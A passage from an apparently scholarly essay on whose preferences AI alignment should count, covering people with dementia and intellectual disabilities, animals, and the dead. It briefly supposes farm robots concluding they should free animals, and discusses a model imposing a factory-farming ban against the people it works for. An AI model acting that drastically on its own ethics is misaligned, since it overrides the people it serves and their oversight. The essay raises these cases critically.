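Stable answers can still be wrong, since a person who always points to the happiest face gives the same answer whatever they feel. As a check, the researchers asked people to show how they felt by adjusting the brightness of a light bulb. The settings matched the second round of answers only weakly, though somewhat better among those who had understood the questions best. The study is therefore better evidence that these adults had something stable to report than that their scores measured well-being accurately.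 A developer who had used only the computer version might have concluded that they had nothing to report.

### The consistency argument

People often justify excluding children by saying that they don't understand the choices well enough. The consistency argument is that this reason should apply to everyone. Suppose a developer gives applicants a comprehension test with a pass mark of 70. A 13-year-old scores 85, a 40-year-old with a mild intellectual disability scores 60, and a 50-year-old with no diagnosis, who hates reading, scores 65. If competence is the criterion, the developer should accept the 13-year-old and reject both adults. If it does the opposite, it must have some other reason, which it should state.

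The law in many Western countries does something similar to the second option. It presumes that adults, but only some children, can make their own medical decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains.

One reply is that testing everyone would be impractical, as it would be with voters. This objection has little force here because AI developers already test annotators individually, so letting a 13-year-old sit the same test would take little extra work.

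Another reply is that exclusion by age is temporary. Everyone spends about the same number of years below an age limit, so over a whole life it disadvantages nobody relative to anyone else. An adult who fails a test because of a lifelong disability, however, may never be included. This difference justifies treating the 40-year-old better than the 13-year-old despite the 40-year-old's lower score, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the 13-year-old could say now about a product she uses.

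Defenders of age limits can add that an individual test marks some adults as inferior to their fellow citizens, which an age limit does not do. How much this matters depends on the task, because losing the vote is a public loss of status and being turned down for a job checking tax advice is not.

A developer could also accept the argument's conclusion and exclude every adult who fails the test. This is easy to defend when annotators check drug doses, because their mistakes could hurt other people, but much harder when the question is whether a reminder to take a tablet made sense to the person taking it. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) notes that someone who cannot run his business may still understand the decision whether to stay at home or enter an institution. Testing people on the particular question would include many adults whom a general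 test excludes, as well as some children.

### Margo's directive

People who once had full capacity can leave two conflicting sets of evidence. According to *Advance Directives*, Andrew Firlik, when he was a medical student, met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, recount a problem that Dworkin later based on her story. In his version, Margo made it clear before her illness that she did not want her life extended if she developed advanced dementia. She now has advanced dementia, is plainly happy, and catches a pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

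Dworkin asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. On what he calls the evidentiary view, the reason is that people usually know their own interests best. He prefers the integrity view, on which people are entitled to shape their lives around their own convictions, even if they do it badly. He points out that we let people smoke even when they think they shouldn't, so we can't be relying on their judgement of what is good for them. The two views correspond roughly to Coyne's distinction between annotators as evidence and annotators as authorities.

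On the evidentiary view, Margo's instruction is weak because she was judging a condition she had never experienced. On the integrity view it is decisive, and the doctors should withhold the antibiotics. She made a judgement about the shape of her whole life and no longer has the general capacity to revise it, so her present enjoyment does not count as a change of mind.

Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man later needs blood and pleads for it because he finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him. If the man demands blood because an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled to have received it once he recovers, Dworkin thinks they should refuse. He argues that the cases differ because only the sane man is able to change his mind. Expected regret cannot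 explain the difference, he says, because we would give the sane man blood even if we were confident that he would regret it tomorrow.

This shows that expected regret is not enough to justify overriding a plea, but leaves open whether it is necessary. The question matters here because Margo will never recover enough to be appalled by the antibiotics. Dworkin also assumes that she is the same person who gave the instruction. He accepts that many of his conclusions fail if personal identity does not survive severe dementia, in which case the instruction would be one person's order to let another die.

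The law professor Rebecca Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she bases such limits on the shortcomings of deciding in advance and on society's duties to people living with disabilities. On this view Margo should get the antibiotics, because without them she would lose a life she enjoys, and nothing in her present behaviour suggests she wants to lose it. The drawback is that a healthy woman who dreads spending her last years as Margo does cannot be sure of preventing it.

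In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, which concern how well their lives go rather than how they feel from moment to moment. She thinks many can, because they can still value things. The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) describes the capacity to value as being able to care about something in a lasting and meaningful way.

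Being able to value something is a lower threshold than full decision-making, because it does not require a view of one's life as a whole. A retired nurse with dementia, for example, might worry every day about whether the other residents are comfortable. She can't say what year it is and couldn't organise a visit to the room next door, but she values the residents' comfort, and staff can help her act on that. If she wants a biscuit but forgets about it as soon as the tin is out of sight, she only desires it.

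It is unclear from Margo's story whether she cares about her painting, as the nurse cares about the residents, or only enjoys it. If she cares about it, she has present values that deserve respect and give her a reason to live. If she only enjoys it, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the directive aside, although Dresser's still does. The lower threshold may matter even more for adults with lifelong intellectual disabilities. Some of them would never have met Dworkin's standard, so under it other people would decide what was best for them throughout their lives.

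### Support instead of substitution

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and requires governments to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that governments should replace guardianship, in which somebody else decides, with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their view of her best interests. Australia and Canada, however, declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

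Suppose a woman with Down syndrome wants to move in with her boyfriend, and her family thinks she would be safer at home. A guardian with power over where she lives could refuse. A supporter could go through the rent with her, take her to see the flat and tell her what worries the family, but the decision would remain hers. A supporter who wants a particular answer might steer her towards it, so Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

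A developer could apply the same idea to find out which of two spoken medicine reminders suits a man with a moderate intellectual disability. He could use each reminder for a few days, answer some practice questions, and then choose between two pictures that stand for the reminders, or answer "both are fine" or "don't know". An ordinary comparison task would show him two paragraphs and ask for a rating.

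Someone he trusts could repeat or rephrase the question but not recommend an answer. This person should not be responsible for his care. Fellinger and colleagues chose interviewers who knew the participants but did not look after them, so that nobody would feel pressure to give a pleasing answer. If the supporter chooses for him, the developer should record that as a proxy's answer.

The developer could then test several reminders in this way and repeat the choices with the pictures in reversed positions. If the man always points to the right-hand picture, he will choose a different reminder every time the pictures are reversed. If he points at random between two pictures, he has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing the same reminder on at least nine out of ten repeats. Nine or more matches would therefore be good evidence that he has preferences.

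These comparisons would be slow, so the man would complete far fewer of them than a crowdworker. The developer could give each person the same total weight so that this doesn't reduce his influence.

### How carers' answers differ

Some people cannot answer even with support, so a relative or carer may have to answer for them. Researchers can check how well this works by asking both people the same questions while the person can still answer.

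Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, combined 96 studies of people with dementia and their proxies, most of whom were relatives. When proxies gave their own opinion, they rated the person's quality of life 0.53 standard deviations lower than the person did. When they tried to answer as the person would, the gap was 0.25.

The smaller figure probably makes the proxies look more accurate than they were. On the DEMQOL questionnaire, proxies rated people's lives as better than the people themselves did. The DEMQOL and its variants supplied more than half of the results from proxies who were trying to answer as the person would, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. Still, the gap also shrank on the three other measures with results under both instructions, so the instruction itself probably helps.

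When a person with dementia and her carer disagree about her quality of life, the carer may be right. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that people with dementia compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with how they used to be. The person may be unaware of some of her symptoms, and exhaustion may affect the carer's answer. But a developer that relied only on carers would usually conclude that people with dementia have worse lives than they themselves believe.

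An AI system that learned from carers' ratings could not correct them by adding a constant to every score. In an Austrian study, carers rated residents' quality of life at 3.81 out of 5 on average, even though they were told to answer from the residents' point of view. Residents rated their own at 4.23. Adding 0.42 to each carer's score would correct the average, but it would not show which residents were unhappy. On a measure that ignores any constant gap, agreement between carers and residents was only 0.31 in the first round, while agreement among carers was 0.61. Agreement among carers is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are right.

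*Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*, a study of adults with intellectual disabilities in Ireland, found a correlation of 0.80 between people's own total scores and observers' scores. The correlation was highest for independence, at 0.91, and lowest for well-being, at 0.69. But *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review, found that self-reports and observers' reports differed most on independence. Younger adults in particular felt that their carers held them back. A carer who answers a question about someone's independence is partly judging her own conduct, so her answer is a poor substitute for the person's own.

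### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient are usually told to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies that compared patients' choices in imaginary scenarios with relatives' guesses. The relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. People whom patients had chosen to decide for them did no better than next of kin.

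Results for dementia vary more. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists one study of 60 pairs in which carers were right only 39 per cent of the time on average, and another in which carers underestimated how much 16 of 24 values mattered to the person. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. Some of the studies listed in that paper found large improvements, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which talking beforehand only made relatives less likely to say they did not know.

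Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and relatives were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

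Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate while their errors harm different people. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Among 100 such patients, the rule would be right about 75 and wrong about all 25 who wanted to live. Relatives who were right 75 per cent of the time about both groups would also be right about 75 patients, including about 19 of the 25 who wanted to live. The researchers recognise that the rule misses this minority, and propose adding characteristics such as age and religion to identify more of these patients.

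Researchers have since built predictors with machine learning. Georg Starke and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on the sort of data in health records and a third on richer personal information. The most accurate model was right 70.6 per cent of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. The partners were right about 58 per cent of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure.

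Many partners said they did not know, whereas a model always gives an answer, so part of its lead may come from guessing. The accuracy figure also means little unless we know what share of participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a rule that predicted yes for everyone would have been 65 per cent accurate.

Language models can use a person's earlier choices to predict others. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted the others with about 70 per cent accuracy. Given only five, its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. A method like this needs evidence from before the patient lost capacity, and many patients will not have left any.

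Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and adapt a language model to one patient's emails, health records and interviews. They answer many objections. Some critics say that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons, which a model cannot do. Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. Others worry that the model will fall back on the most common views in its original training data, which would hurt people with unusual wishes most. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem to test for. They agree that social media posts may show a person's public image more than her values, and they want relatives and doctors to stay involved.

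The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check a prediction against the patient it concerns. Accuracy figures come from people who can still say what they would want in an imaginary case. A patient who recovers can comment afterwards, but Earp and colleagues note that the illness may have changed her mind. They suggest also testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity, using only older records. They also argue that relatives' guesses face the same problem.

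These predictors estimate what a patient wanted when she could last decide for herself. An adult with a lifelong intellectual disability may never have been able to decide for herself, in which case there may be nothing to predict. Margo once could, and a perfectly accurate predictor would repeat the wishes already recorded in her directive. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's current attitudes may deserve weight in their own right, but a prediction of her earlier wishes cannot determine how much.

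## Animals

Animal scientists can check a farmer's answers about a cow by giving her options, or making her work for something, and recording what she does. They can't ask her, as researchers can ask many of the people whom carers look after.

### Asking without words

In a simple choice test, a mouse enters a T-shaped maze with something different at the end of each arm. The experimenter assumes that the mouse prefers whatever is in the arm it enters first or stays in longer. This assumption can be wrong. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes mice that had strongly preferred almond milk in earlier tests. When offered almond milk and apple juice in a maze, they visited both arms equally and rarely drank anything. They may have liked the drinks equally, or they may not have been choosing between drinks at all. Similarly, an annotator who picks each of two replies half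 the time may like them equally or may not be comparing them at all.

A choice between two options also does not show how much the animal wants the one it picks. Demand tests measure this by making the animal work for each portion, for example by pressing a lever, and then increasing the work required. Suppose a mouse takes 100 portions of food and 100 of almond milk a day when each portion requires five presses. When each requires ten, it still takes 95 portions of food but only 30 of almond milk. If the experimenter plots portions taken against presses required on logarithmic axes, the line for food has a slope of about −0.07 and the line for almond milk about −1.7. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* explains that a shallow slope suggests a necessity and a steep one a luxury. Experimenters can also make animals work to avoid something unpleasant, according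 to *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the 10 million lactating cows in the United States can go out to pasture in the grazing season. Von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, compared how much weight cows would push on a gate to reach pasture with how much they would push for fresh feed. They needed the comparison because the weight a cow will push also depends on her strength. The cows worked at least as hard for pasture as for feed, and they worked hardest for pasture in the evening. Earlier studies had found that cows typically stay indoors during the day, so a researcher who offered a free choice only at noon might have concluded that they did not care about pasture.

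How hard a cow pushes on the gate therefore gives at least a rough measure of how strongly she wants something. The comparisons in the Pell Grant example lacked such a measure.

The tests have other weaknesses. *A history-based method to estimate animal preference* points out that animals may choose differently from one test to the next, and combines results from successive tests on fish to find which preferences last. Past experience also affects choices, so a hen that has never stood on grass may avoid it at first. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* warns that an animal may choose what is bad for it in the long run, for example by overeating. Tests that make animals work for a reward can also mislead, because an animal in a bare cage with nothing else to do may enjoy pressing the lever, according to *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote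 Animal Welfare*. The same paper found few robust data on how strongly animals prefer things.

The experimenter also decides which options to offer. If a sow can choose only between concrete and slats, her choice shows which floor she dislikes less, but not whether she would prefer straw. Most of these problems also affect human annotators, who choose from a short list that somebody else wrote. The problems are reasons to repeat the tests and vary the options. Developers who accept them in human data can hardly use them to justify ignoring animals.

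### Inferring a reward from movement

Inverse reinforcement learning needs only a record of behaviour to work out a reward. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied it to the roundworm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end than the other, and tracked them for an hour. The three plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C.

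A worm cannot know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature was changing. They assumed that its next state depends partly on its momentum and partly on what it is seeking:

probability of moving from state s to state s′ ∝ P(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′))

Here P is the probability that the worm would reach the new state by drifting, and v is the value of that state, which is the future reward the worm can expect from there minus the penalty for steering. If drifting would make a warmer and a cooler state equally likely, and the warmer one has a value one unit higher, the worm moves to the warmer one 73 per cent of the time. The choice formula for annotators gives the same figure when β is 1 and the gap in reward is one unit.

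The researchers searched for the values that made the recorded movements most probable and calculated the reward for each state. For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. Colder worms favoured warming up, and hotter ones favoured cooling down. The worms also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Worms that had gone hungry at 20°C instead moved away from that temperature. Simulated fed worms using the recovered values also gathered near 20°C. The method did not explain the worms' sharp turns because these were too rare in the data.

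The recovered reward peaks at 20°C and predicts the fed worms' movement impressively well. The worms were seeking a temperature at which they had once eaten, but there was no food on the plates, so reaching it did them no obvious good. The same method would recover a reward for 20°C from a thermostat set to that temperature, even though a thermostat has no welfare.

Brain measurements can help check the rewards inferred from an animal's behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward, and compared these rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. This is some evidence that the method picked up part of what drove the mice, though a mouse can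 be strongly driven towards something that harms it.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) lets the reward change over time, as it presumably does when a mouse gets hungry or tired. Its experiments start in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true reward, and then move to real mice, where they have no known true reward to check the inferred one against.

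Armstrong and Mindermann described this identification problem for humans, but people have weaker intuitions about animals. A pig in a bare crate may chew the bars for hours. An algorithm trained only on this pig's behaviour could infer that pigs like bars best. People can recognise the mistake only if they know how pigs behave when they have straw and room to move.

### A robot in the barn

Baum uses livestock to show what could happen if developers leave this evidence out. Robots already manage animals on some farms, and the work suits them because it is repetitive, as well as unpleasant and dangerous for people. If the robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuse of animals in factory farms, or even make it worse if managers' callousness replaces farmhands' empathy.

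A robot might learn when to open a barn door from a dairy manager's records, which show the door open on 5 evenings out of 100. If it always makes the more common choice, it will never open the door. A farmhand who felt sorry for a restless cow might have let her out now and then, but the manager's records don't include those occasions.

Cows will work at least as hard at a weighted gate to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed, which the manager supplies every day. A robot that gave weight to their effort would need a reason to supply feed but withhold pasture. The manager's reason is that feed produces milk, and that reflects only human interests. In Baum's best case, robots that learn from both humans and livestock find ways to treat the animals better without reducing the food supply. Where they can't, production might fall, and in the extreme case the robots might conclude that they should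 free the animals.

Baum does not think learning from livestock would be easy. Researchers can watch a cow or scan her brain, but they do not know what it is like to be one, so they would have to build sweeping assumptions into the robot. The gate test reduces the guesswork for one question, but nobody has run a similar test for most of the decisions a farm robot would make.

Different human data would also change the result. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues cite surveys in which the public and farmers said pasture matters to cows. A robot that learned from those answers would open the door more often than one that learned from the manager's records. The cows' treatment would still depend on how much people cared about them, as it does when economists count animals only through what people will pay to protect them.

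### What language models have picked up

Much of the text that language models learn from treats eating and hunting animals as normal. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reflect this attitude. Speciesism means discriminating against a being because of its species. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,003 statements they counted as speciesist, such as a remark about a soft new pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

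On average, the models called 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent wrong. They condemned fur most often, at 49 per cent, followed by hunting at 38, leather at 30 and meat at 28. This order roughly follows Western opinion. Newer models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet called 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the statements wrong.

The 86 per cent figure is less informative than it looks because every statement in the set was speciesist by the researchers' definition, so a model that answered "speciesist" every time would have scored 100 per cent. The 34 per cent figure has no human benchmark. Someone who thinks it is fine to wear leather would also not regard a low score as a fault.

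The second set of tests does have human benchmarks, because the researchers gave seven models the same questions that people in the United States had answered in earlier studies.

| Task | Human participants | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist views, from 1 to 7 | About 3.6 on average | From 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Saving one human or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Adults favoured humans; children aged 5 to 9 did so much less | Nearly always saved the human |
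| Saving a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental ability | Favoured the human | No preference |
| Saving a human or a more able chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |

The models expressed less speciesist views than people, but favoured humans more strongly when lives were at stake. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models care about mental ability more than species, and assume that humans have more of it. If so, the bias would also affect some humans. When the choice was between two people, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with greater mental ability, while human participants had only a weak tendency to do so. A system with this preference would be dangerous for people with severe cognitive impairments. But the questions emphasised mental ability, and the models might have used any trait emphasised in this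 way. The models had probably also seen the surveys in training.

Researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with it 59.4 per cent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95 per cent of the time. They justified violence in 19.4 per cent of the continuations about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of those about the other animals. Pigs and dogs are too similar in their capacity to suffer for that to explain the gap, but people in Western countries treat them very differently.

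Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that the causes are the training text and later training on human preferences, but they did not test this. One test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data include judgements made on animals' behalf. The models in the study are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Extrapolating humans only

A system might avoid these biases if it followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what people would want after much more thought. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. A system following CEV would correct everyone's wishes about the future in this way and act where the corrected wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10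 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. CEV also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Only living humans take part at the start. Yudkowsky would let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. Arbital gives three reasons for not including all mammals from the beginning:

- It could be a mistake to include them, and hard to undo. If it is right, humans will come to see that after enough reflection and do it themselves.
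- Animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. They might outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals.
- People who do not care about animals might think it unfair to give them votes. Those who do care can spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third, which is political. Animals do not sponsor the project, permit it or get angry about being left out, but neither do infants, whom CEV includes. Arbital's reasons for including infants are that they will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Many animals will also be present in the future, and neither the relatives' possible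 offence nor a simple boundary shows that a baby's wishes matter more than a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky also recognises that reflection might not protect outsiders. He considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about fairness, and the rest vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. The selfish voters would lose nothing by this. The safeguard proposed on Arbital is to extrapolate the project's contributors and let them veto the result, so the process would still consult only humans.

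### Including every sentient being

Moret would extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, meaning the capacity for good or bad experiences. The system would model a squirrel's mind, for example, and estimate what that mind would want if it knew more and could think for longer. It would not alter the actual squirrel. Moret argues that a squirrel's inability to reflect on its values is no reason to exclude it, because humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either.

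The number of animals is an obvious difficulty. Humans kill more than 100 billion farmed fish a year, about 12 for every person alive, and Baum notes that bacteria would outweigh everyone else if they had standing. Moret's threshold would probably exclude bacteria, but someone would still have to decide how much each fish counts. Moret does address minds that the AI system itself could create. A system that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could fill the world with digital minds that were very easy to please, so Moret would have it consult only those who exist at each moment and add others once they come into existence.

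Moret replies to the worry about alien or violent wishes by arguing that the victims would have a say as well. A fox may want to kill rabbits, but the rabbits have a very strong wish not to suffer, and any plan that caused suffering on a vast scale would create just as many objectors. Under CEV, by contrast, only the humans who cared about the victims would object. This is a good answer to the worry about god-emperors, but it also suggests that the system might try to end predation, since a fox kills many rabbits in its life. People who worry about wild animal suffering might welcome that, but many others would be appalled.

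The extrapolated answer might also owe more to the designers' additions than to the squirrel. If it is doubtful that every person has an underlying rational self, it is even harder to believe that a squirrel has a well-informed, reflective one. Moret's argument relies on the wish to be free of intense suffering, which needs hardly any extrapolation. A designer could count the squirrel's suffering directly, as an interest, without guessing what a wiser squirrel would want.

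Moret accepts that most people would probably vote against the proposal. But a vote among humans is only fair if humans alone have a claim to be represented, and the all-affected principle would give animals a claim too. Moret adds that if people in earlier centuries had made this choice according to what was socially acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans.

That is a fair reply to the charge of injustice, but opponents could still fight the proposal. Moret concedes that a backlash could leave animals worse off than under CEV. A system that valued digital minds might also create enormous numbers of them and fail to detect that they were suffering. Moret therefore argues only that including all sentient beings would be better if it could be done successfully, and leaves open whether anyone should try.

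### Would reflection be enough?

All this would matter less if humans came to care about animals after enough thought, and there is some evidence that they would. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 per cent of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of non-philosophers. However, people who already worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics, and 40 per cent of ethicists did not rate eating meat as bad even after years of professional reflection.

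The ethicists also ate meat at about the same rate as other philosophers. CEV would probably follow their opinions about eating meat rather than what they eat, because it is meant to extrapolate people as they wish they were. If Fred wanted to kill a man he hated but sincerely believed that hatred was no reason to kill, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

In the sinking-boat study, by contrast, children favoured humans over dogs and pigs much less than adults did, which suggests that growing up in the United States today makes people care less about animals relative to humans. CEV is based on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and nobody knows whether more growing up would reverse this change or continue it.

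The prospects also differ between farmed and wild animals. A superintelligent system could make cheap meat without animals, so people would lose little by sparing hens and pigs. Wild animals are a harder case, because protecting them from hunger and predators may mean changing the nature that many people love. Michael Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, gives an 80 per cent chance that a system built on something like CEV would be good for animals, and a 50 per cent chance for one built with today's popular methods. These are personal guesses, and he describes the second as close to having no information.

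Companies today write down values and train models to weigh them, rather than extrapolating anyone's values. Dickens reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the things to consider. This entry gives animals' interests some weight even when users don't raise them, but it does not specify how much weight, or what a cow's interests are. Dickens doubts that a model trained on this text would ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for. He also doubts that anyone should want it to, because a system willing to act so drastically on its own ethical views could be catastrophic if those views were even slightly wrong.

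## The dead

Language models learn from the dead because their pretraining text includes writing whose authors have died, though few AI developers have decided to consult the dead. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* calls language models "historical texts themselves".

### Who left a record

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report collecting 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, and estimate that they could gather well over a trillion. Someone who was 20 in 1930 would now be 116, so nearly everyone who wrote this text is dead.

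The dead's share of an ordinary model's training text is harder to estimate. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted recent events only slightly better than old ones, probably because it had seen more modern text. But this result is a weak guide to the age of the training text, since a model can learn about 1750 from an encyclopedia article written in 2015.

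Preference data also remain in use after the people who supplied them die. Researchers were still using PRISM's ratings in 2026. If 0.5 per cent of PRISM's 1,500 participants die each year, about 22 will have died within three years. Their ratings will count as much as before, although they can no longer change their minds.

Most people who have lived left no writing. Many could not write, and some American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to do so. Of those who wrote, few produced anything that a library kept and later scanned. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a warning that which archives survive, what gets digitised and which languages dominate all shape what a model learns about the past.

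Luo and colleagues' own collection, which runs from 1700 to 1913, shows how narrow such a collection can be. Books from Harvard's libraries, weighted towards American publications, supply 97.7 per cent of its 54 billion tokens, while trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supply 0.07 per cent. A maid who could not write had her best chance of appearing in the collection if she gave evidence at one of these trials, because somebody took down what she said.

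Copyright law also affects whose writing is used. Books published before 1931 are free to use in the United States, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why the supply of training text peaks in the century before that date. A developer can therefore include an author from 1890 more easily than one from 1950, whatever either of them valued.

In survey terms, the sampling frame is what libraries kept and scanned, so weighting cannot recover the views of people whose words nobody wrote down.

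### Inferring values from an unbroken vase

People also leave evidence in what they built and what they took care not to break. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a machine could learn from this evidence. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she probably cares about it.

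The method scores each candidate reward by how probable it makes the room as the robot finds it. Since the robot did not see what Alice did earlier, it adds up every past that could have led to this room:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over every past that ends in s₀

Here s₀ is the present state of the room and θ is the candidate reward. The robot calculates the probability of one past by multiplying the probabilities of each of Alice's actions and each of the room's responses. As in the choice formula for annotators, Alice usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes.

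Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could have walked through the vase, over a carpet or across bare floor. That gives 243 possible pasts, of which 32 leave the vase intact. If she does not care which way she goes, each past is equally likely, so the chance that the vase is intact is 13 per cent. If she dislikes breaking vases, that chance is much higher.

| Candidate reward | Chance of avoiding the vase on each crossing | Chance that it survives all five |
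|---|---|---|
| Alice cares about neither vases nor carpets | 67% | 13% |
| She dislikes breaking vases | 99% | 95% |
| She dislikes breaking vases and likes walking on carpets | 99% | 95% |

The intact vase is therefore about seven times as probable if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. The last two rows have the same score because walking on this carpet leaves no trace, so the robot cannot tell whether she likes carpets. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that shows footprints. If that carpet is spotless, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

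Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knows how its surroundings work and which features might matter, such as broken vases. It also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. In small simulated worlds, a robot using their algorithm avoided breaking the vase, and inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. But it broke the vase when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase there was no evidence that she cared about it.

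Adding up every possible past works only in very simple worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained models to simulate people's actions backwards from the present. Their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state.

The method does not require Alice to be alive. A robot in an old city could treat the parks and drains as evidence of what past residents wanted. But the problem of the distant vase would be much more common. For example, medieval villagers left the ozone layer intact, but they could not have damaged it. Shah and colleagues give the similar case of oxygen in the air, which people want but did not put there.

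The method also treats the past as the work of one person, whereas a city reflects disputes that some people lost. If a library built in 1900 has steps and no ramp, a robot might infer that people did not mind keeping wheelchair users out. Wheelchair users did mind, but they had no control over the building budget. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, which would help only if the robot had some evidence of what the losing side wanted. They also note that the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are. A robot that relied on it might resist adding a ramp.

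### Models that stop at a chosen date

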